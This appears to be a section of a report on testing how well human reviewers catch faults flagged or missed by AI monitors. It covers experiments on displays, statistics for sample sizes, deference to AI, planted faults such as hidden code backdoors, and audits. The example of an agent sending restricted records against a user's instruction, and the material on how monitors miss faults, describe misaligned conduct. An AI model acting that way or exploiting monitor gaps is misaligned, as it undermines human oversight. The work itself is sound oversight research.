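A test that counts only the faults caught would reward a reviewer who rejects everything. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by pairing unsafe requests with harmless ones. Eighty volunteers, 20 for each of four displays, decided whether to approve an agent's actions. In one example, the agent asks to send an approved auditor a file it built from records the user had said not to share.

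| What people saw | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Details, the user's restriction and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with the action's combined effect spelled out | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

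People approved far fewer unsafe requests with the fuller displays, but they also turned down slightly more harmless ones.

Timing the reviews shows how much extra time an improvement takes. Confidence ratings show whether reviewers know when they might be wrong. These ratings are most useful as probabilities, because the team can then calculate a Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability of being right and the result (1 for right, 0 for wrong). A perfect score is 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, the Brier score improved from 0.210 with the short description to 0.143 with the fullest display.

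The team should also analyze confidence in wrong decisions separately. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people write programs with a coding agent that sometimes produced a defect the automatic checks didn't catch. A passed check is much like a missing flag. Participants were told that the checks covered only basic functionality, but they fixed only 28 of 71 such defects. In 34 of the 43 cases where they missed one, they rated their confidence that the program met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5.

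Reviewers' opinions of a display therefore can't replace a count of faults. In *Atlas*, Suh, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked 14 researchers to compare two displays of long agent runs. The participants reported understanding the agent's decisions better with the new display. Such feedback is useful to a designer, but people can feel well informed and still miss the error, as they did with the display that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested.

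### An experiment that isolates coarseness

To measure the effect of coarseness, a team has to vary only how precise the flag is. All reviewers would see the same outputs, with the same known faults, and the team would randomly assign each reviewer to one of four groups.

| Group | What reviewers see on the blood-pressure report |
|---|---|
| No flag | The report alone |
| Whole-output flag | "This report contains a factual error", at the top |
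| Located flag | "This claim contains a factual error", beside claim 14 |
| Located flag with scope statement | The same flag, plus a line listing which claims the monitor checked |

Comparing the middle two groups shows the effect of location. Their flags need the same colour and nearly the same wording. Neither flag should quote the trial paper, because the quotation could then explain the difference. Everyone should also be told the same thing about how common faults are. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), an AI reviewer that was told 3% of drafts had errors, when 30% did, looked up about seven fewer figures per draft. People may respond similarly.

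In the first round, every flag is correct and every fault is flagged, so monitor errors can't explain any difference between groups. The set should include fault-free reports without flags, to measure how much of their content reviewers keep.

The second round uses new reviewers and a monitor that sometimes misses faults. Some faulty reports carry no flag, and some flagged reports contain a second fault that the located flag doesn't mark. Half of the missed faults should be in claims the monitor never checked, and half in claims it checked and wrongly passed. If the scope statement works, reviewers will find more faults in the unchecked claims, but they will find fewer in the checked ones if it also makes them too trusting. An average over all the missed faults could hide both effects.

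The group without flags can serve for both rounds if the team recruits everyone at the same time, which makes seven groups in all.

### How many reviewers the test needs

Suppose reviewers find 60% of faults with a whole-output flag, and the team wants to be able to detect a rise to 75% with a located flag. If each reviewer judges one faulty report, the standard formula for the number per group is

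n = [1.96 √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ is 0.60, p₂ is 0.75 and p̄ is their average, 0.675. The answer is about 152 reviewers per group. The 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided 5% test, which would report a difference 5% of the time if none existed. The 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, meaning that the test would detect a real rise of this size four times out of five.

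Detecting smaller effects takes far more people. A rise from 60% to 65% would take about 1,470 per group to detect. Testing three comparisons instead of one also increases the risk of a false positive, and a simple correction for that raises the required group size from 152 to about 203.

Giving each reviewer many reports reduces the number of people, but less than it seems to. A careful reviewer tends to be careful every time, so 12 judgments from one person carry less information than one judgment from each of 12 people. If ρ is the correlation between two judgments by the same reviewer, and each reviewer judges m faulty reports, the number of reviewers per group becomes

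152 × (1 + (m − 1)ρ) / m.

If each reviewer judges 12 reports and the correlation between judgments by the same reviewer is 0.1, the team needs about 27 reviewers. Treating every judgment as independent would give an estimate of 13. Even if each reviewer could judge an unlimited number of reports, the team would need at least 16 reviewers.

Some faults are also much harder to find than others. In the coding experiment, the share of participants who fixed the hidden defect ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another. A test with 27 reviewers and only two reports would therefore provide little evidence about reports beyond those two. The usual solution is a mixed-effects model, which estimates how much results vary between reviewers and between reports, and accounts for both when calculating the uncertainty.

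Hossain and colleagues analysed their 960 decisions this way. After adjustment, spelling out the combined effect reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points compared with the log, but the plausible range ran from a reduction of 19.7 to an increase of 3.8. By the formula above, confirming a difference of the size they observed would take about 460 unsafe requests per group, even if every decision were independent, and they had only 120. They also couldn't rule out a drop of five percentage points or more in approvals of harmless requests. A team that wants to show that its flags don't reduce such approvals should decide beforehand how large a drop it would accept, then test whether the data exclude a bigger one.

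Quotations stopped helping DeepMind's fact-checkers once they had more experience, so a team whose reviewers work with flags every day should test the flags on people who are used to them.

### Comparing reviewers with simple deference

Reviewers can score well without using any judgment if they just agree with an AI that is usually right. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) showed in *Confirmation Bias* that it can be hard to score better than this. They hired 106 freelancers in the UK to each answer 48 two-choice questions over several weeks, on contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language.

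For each question, participants first estimated the probability of each possible answer. They then read an answer from GPT-4, revised their estimates, researched the question online for about 20 minutes without using AI, and gave final estimates. They knew the AI was usually, but not always, right. Its accuracy was 75%. Half of the participants also received a list of research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them test its answer.

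Each participant did about 16 hours of research. Those with the list were right 73% of the time and those without it 74%, a difference that could easily be chance. Someone who accepted all of the AI's answers without doing any research would have been right 75% of the time.

Research also made participants more confident in the AI's answers, including the wrong ones, though confidence rose less for those. Many participants said they had found nothing to contradict the AI and took this as support. Recchia and colleagues attribute the pattern to confirmation bias, the tendency to seek and favour evidence for what one already believes. The experiment can't fully separate this bias from reasonable inference, because failing to find a contradiction is some evidence for an answer, and no group did the research without seeing the AI's answer first. When the AI was wrong, experts judged only 39%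 of the list's suggested research questions likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

Deference can also make teamwork look better than it is. Bowman and colleagues (2022) found that people who talked with an AI outperformed both people alone and the AI alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the transcripts and found that, on factual questions, people who reached the right answer had exchanged fewer messages with the AI. Perhaps participants relied on their own knowledge when they knew the subject and otherwise accepted the AI's answer. That strategy beats either one alone but catches no errors on subjects the person doesn't know, so its advantage disappears as the AI's knowledge overtakes the person's.

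The participants weren't experts, the questions were hard and GPT-4 is an old model, so an editor with the trial paper open may do much better. Any test of flags should still include the comparison, because software could follow a flag without a reviewer. The table shows how two automatic rules would score if 5% of claims were wrong and the monitor correctly marked one wrong claim in each report it flagged.

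| Automatic rule | Faults found, flagged | Sound content kept, flagged | Faults found, unflagged | Sound content kept, unflagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discard flagged reports, accept the rest | 100% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Cut the marked claim, accept everything else | 64% | 100% | 0% | 100% |

The second rule finds 64% of the faults in flagged reports without human judgment, so matching that figure would not show that editors who saw located flags add value. They add value by finding unmarked faults, rejecting false alarms, or correcting a claim that the rule would delete.

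The monitor in the test should be about as accurate as the real one. If half of its flags were false alarms, always following the monitor would work badly, and almost any reviewer would seem useful by comparison. However, the test will usually need more faults than real work contains, because otherwise reviewers would see very few. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that most controlled studies of oversight use artificial tasks and indirect measures, so the team should also check how reviewers perform in their normal work.

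### Planting faults in live work

A planted fault is a known error that a team hides among real outputs to see whether anyone catches it. The US Transportation Security Administration does this by projecting fictitious weapons onto airport screeners' X-ray images, and American clinical laboratories have to process test samples without knowing the expected results. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) proposes the same for companies that use AI agents in their own research. Someone would plant flaws, such as a code change with a hidden backdoor, and measure the share that gets past both the monitors and the people who back them up.

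Outside testers have already tried this on Anthropic's and OpenAI's monitors, but Pistillo and colleagues know of no published test of the staff who review what the monitors flag. Anthropic planted a dangerous command in its study of 1,053 testers, but those testers were hired users rather than review staff.

For the team that can do 36 reviews a day, reviewing one flagged and one unflagged planted fault each day would take about 6% of its reviewing time. After 50 working days, it would have 50 results of each kind. If reviewers caught 40 of the 50 flagged faults, their true catch rate would probably be between 67% and 89%. That range is narrow enough to reveal a serious problem, but too wide to detect a small decline and far too wide to compare individual reviewers.

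Planted faults have other costs:

- They can do real harm if a reviewer approves them. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) calls for software to block test actions before they take effect. A false claim planted in a report needs the same protection.
- If approvals become training data, the planted ones have to stay out of it.
- Reviewers who suspect a test may be more careful than usual, so Pistillo and colleagues expect such tests to overstate real detection.
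- Revealing a planted fault may affect the next result. In the coding experiment, people fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came directly after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when a correct program came in between. These numbers are small, but a team could reasonably leave the review after a revealed test out of its figures.
- Secret tests can feel like traps. Telling reviewers that planted faults exist, without saying when, is fairer and loses little.

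Mitchell and colleagues suggest giving reviewers who miss planted errors a break, a change of duties or retraining. Reviewers who expect punishment have a reason to reject anything doubtful, so they would keep less of the sound content.

### Auditing unflagged outputs

Planting faults tests whether people catch the kinds of errors the team thought of. A random audit of unflagged outputs can reveal kinds the team didn't think of and estimate how common they are. If 1% of unflagged outputs were faulty, the chance of finding no faults in 300 random samples would be 0.99^300, or about 5%. Finding none in 300 therefore puts the rate below about 1% with 95% confidence. If the audit finds one fault, that upper limit rises to about 1.6%. For an audit of n samples that finds no faults, the limit is about 3/n.

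The calculation assumes that the auditors find every fault in the samples. If they find only 80%, a clean audit of 300 gives a limit of 1.25%.

A 1% limit on the miss rate may be reassuring when the fault is a misspelt name, but not when it is a deleted database. The company with 10,000 transcripts a day would miss about two bad ones daily with its 30-flag budget, a rate of 0.02%. An audit of 300 transcripts that found no faults couldn't distinguish that rate from nearly 100 misses a day. Confirming a rate below 0.02% would take 15,000 samples without a fault, or almost seven years at six a day. For faults this rare, the team has to rely mainly on testing with planted faults.

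### Approval rates, review times and fading skills

Approval rates and review times are easy to collect, but they are hard to interpret without a measure of how many faults reviewers find. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code by AI agents in public software projects. The reviewers' approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of their reviews to 36.8% in the later half, and they wrote fewer comments. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell. This pattern suggests declining scrutiny, but the agents' code may have improved, and the study did not measure its quality directly.

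The typical delay between code submission and review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours. This delay includes time in the queue, so the increase doesn't necessarily mean that reviewers took more care. A team should instead record how long the output is open on the reviewer's screen.

Even accurate task times are a bad basis for judging people. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants took an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks in which they fixed the hidden defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks in which they missed it. Fixing the defect accounts for part of the gap, but a manager who rewarded speed would still have rewarded the misses. Counting keystrokes would be no better, since participants who fixed the defect spent 62% of the time not typing, possibly because they were reading, compared with 43% for those who missed it.

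Faster review can be an improvement when the display makes information easier to find. In *AgentGUI* (Zhao, Sohn and colleagues, 2026), people answered questions about agent transcripts 38% faster with a new display, and their accuracy rose from 80% to 93%. The study had only eight participants, and one person's very low score on the old display accounted for part of that rise. The questions asked people to look up facts, which is easier than finding a fault nobody has mentioned.

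The number of sources reviewers open may be more informative than the time they spend. The AI reviewer in *Counting the Bandages* caught 32% of planted errors when it could look up one figure, 48% with three and all of them with nine. But reviewers who know someone is counting can open sources without reading them. Mitchell and colleagues warn that any such measure can become a target, and that monitoring reviewers is workplace surveillance that employers could use for other purposes. They recommend removing productivity targets that discourage scrutiny. Reporting these counts for whole teams would also reduce the temptation to game them.

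Mitchell and colleagues' main argument is that overseeing AI wears down the skills it requires. People who mostly approve an agent's work have fewer occasions to look for evidence or do the task themselves, so they become less able to recognise a bad result. The paper argues from research on automation and AI use in many fields and doesn't measure this decline in people who review flags. It does suggest signs to watch for:

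- Reviews get shorter while the approval rate stays the same.
- Reviews take no longer when the agent's work is more complex.
- Reviewers disagree with the agent less and less.
- Reviewers stop asking for more information when the stakes rise.

A good monitor could hide reviewers' loss of skill, because they would still find the faults it marks. Every few months, the team should give reviewers some outputs with known faults and no flags. If they find fewer faults than they used to, they need more practice without the monitor. Mitchell and colleagues recommend regular practice without the monitor in any case.

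### Signs of success and failure

The team should write down what counts as success before it sees the results. "No-flag group" below means reviewers who judged the same outputs without any flags.

| Measure | Pass | Fail |
|---|---|---|
| Faults found, flagged outputs | Higher than in the no-flag group and than under an automatic rule that keeps as much sound content | Reviewers fix the marked fault and miss others, or dismiss correct flags |
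| Sound content kept, flagged outputs | Any loss is within the limit set beforehand | Reviewers cut claims that have no link to the fault |
| Faults found, unflagged outputs | No meaningful drop from the no-flag group | A clear drop, especially in parts the monitor never checked |
| Sound content kept, unflagged outputs | Any loss is within the limit set beforehand | Reviewers reject more sound material although nothing carries a flag |
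| Time | Steady or shorter, with at least as many faults found | Shorter with fewer faults found, or so long that flags go unread |
| Confidence | Clearly higher for right decisions than for wrong ones | High for missed faults, or rising without better decisions |

Flags can help reviewers find more faults in flagged outputs and still reduce the number they find overall. Suppose located flags raise the share of faults found from 60% to 75% in flagged outputs but lower it from 60% to 50% in unflagged ones. If flagged outputs contain 80% of all faults, reviewers find 70% overall, which is more than the 60% they would find without flags. If flagged outputs contain only 30%, reviewers find 57.5%, which is less than they would find without flags. The two effects cancel out when flagged outputs contain 40% of the faults, so whether the same flag improves or worsens judgment can depend on the monitor.
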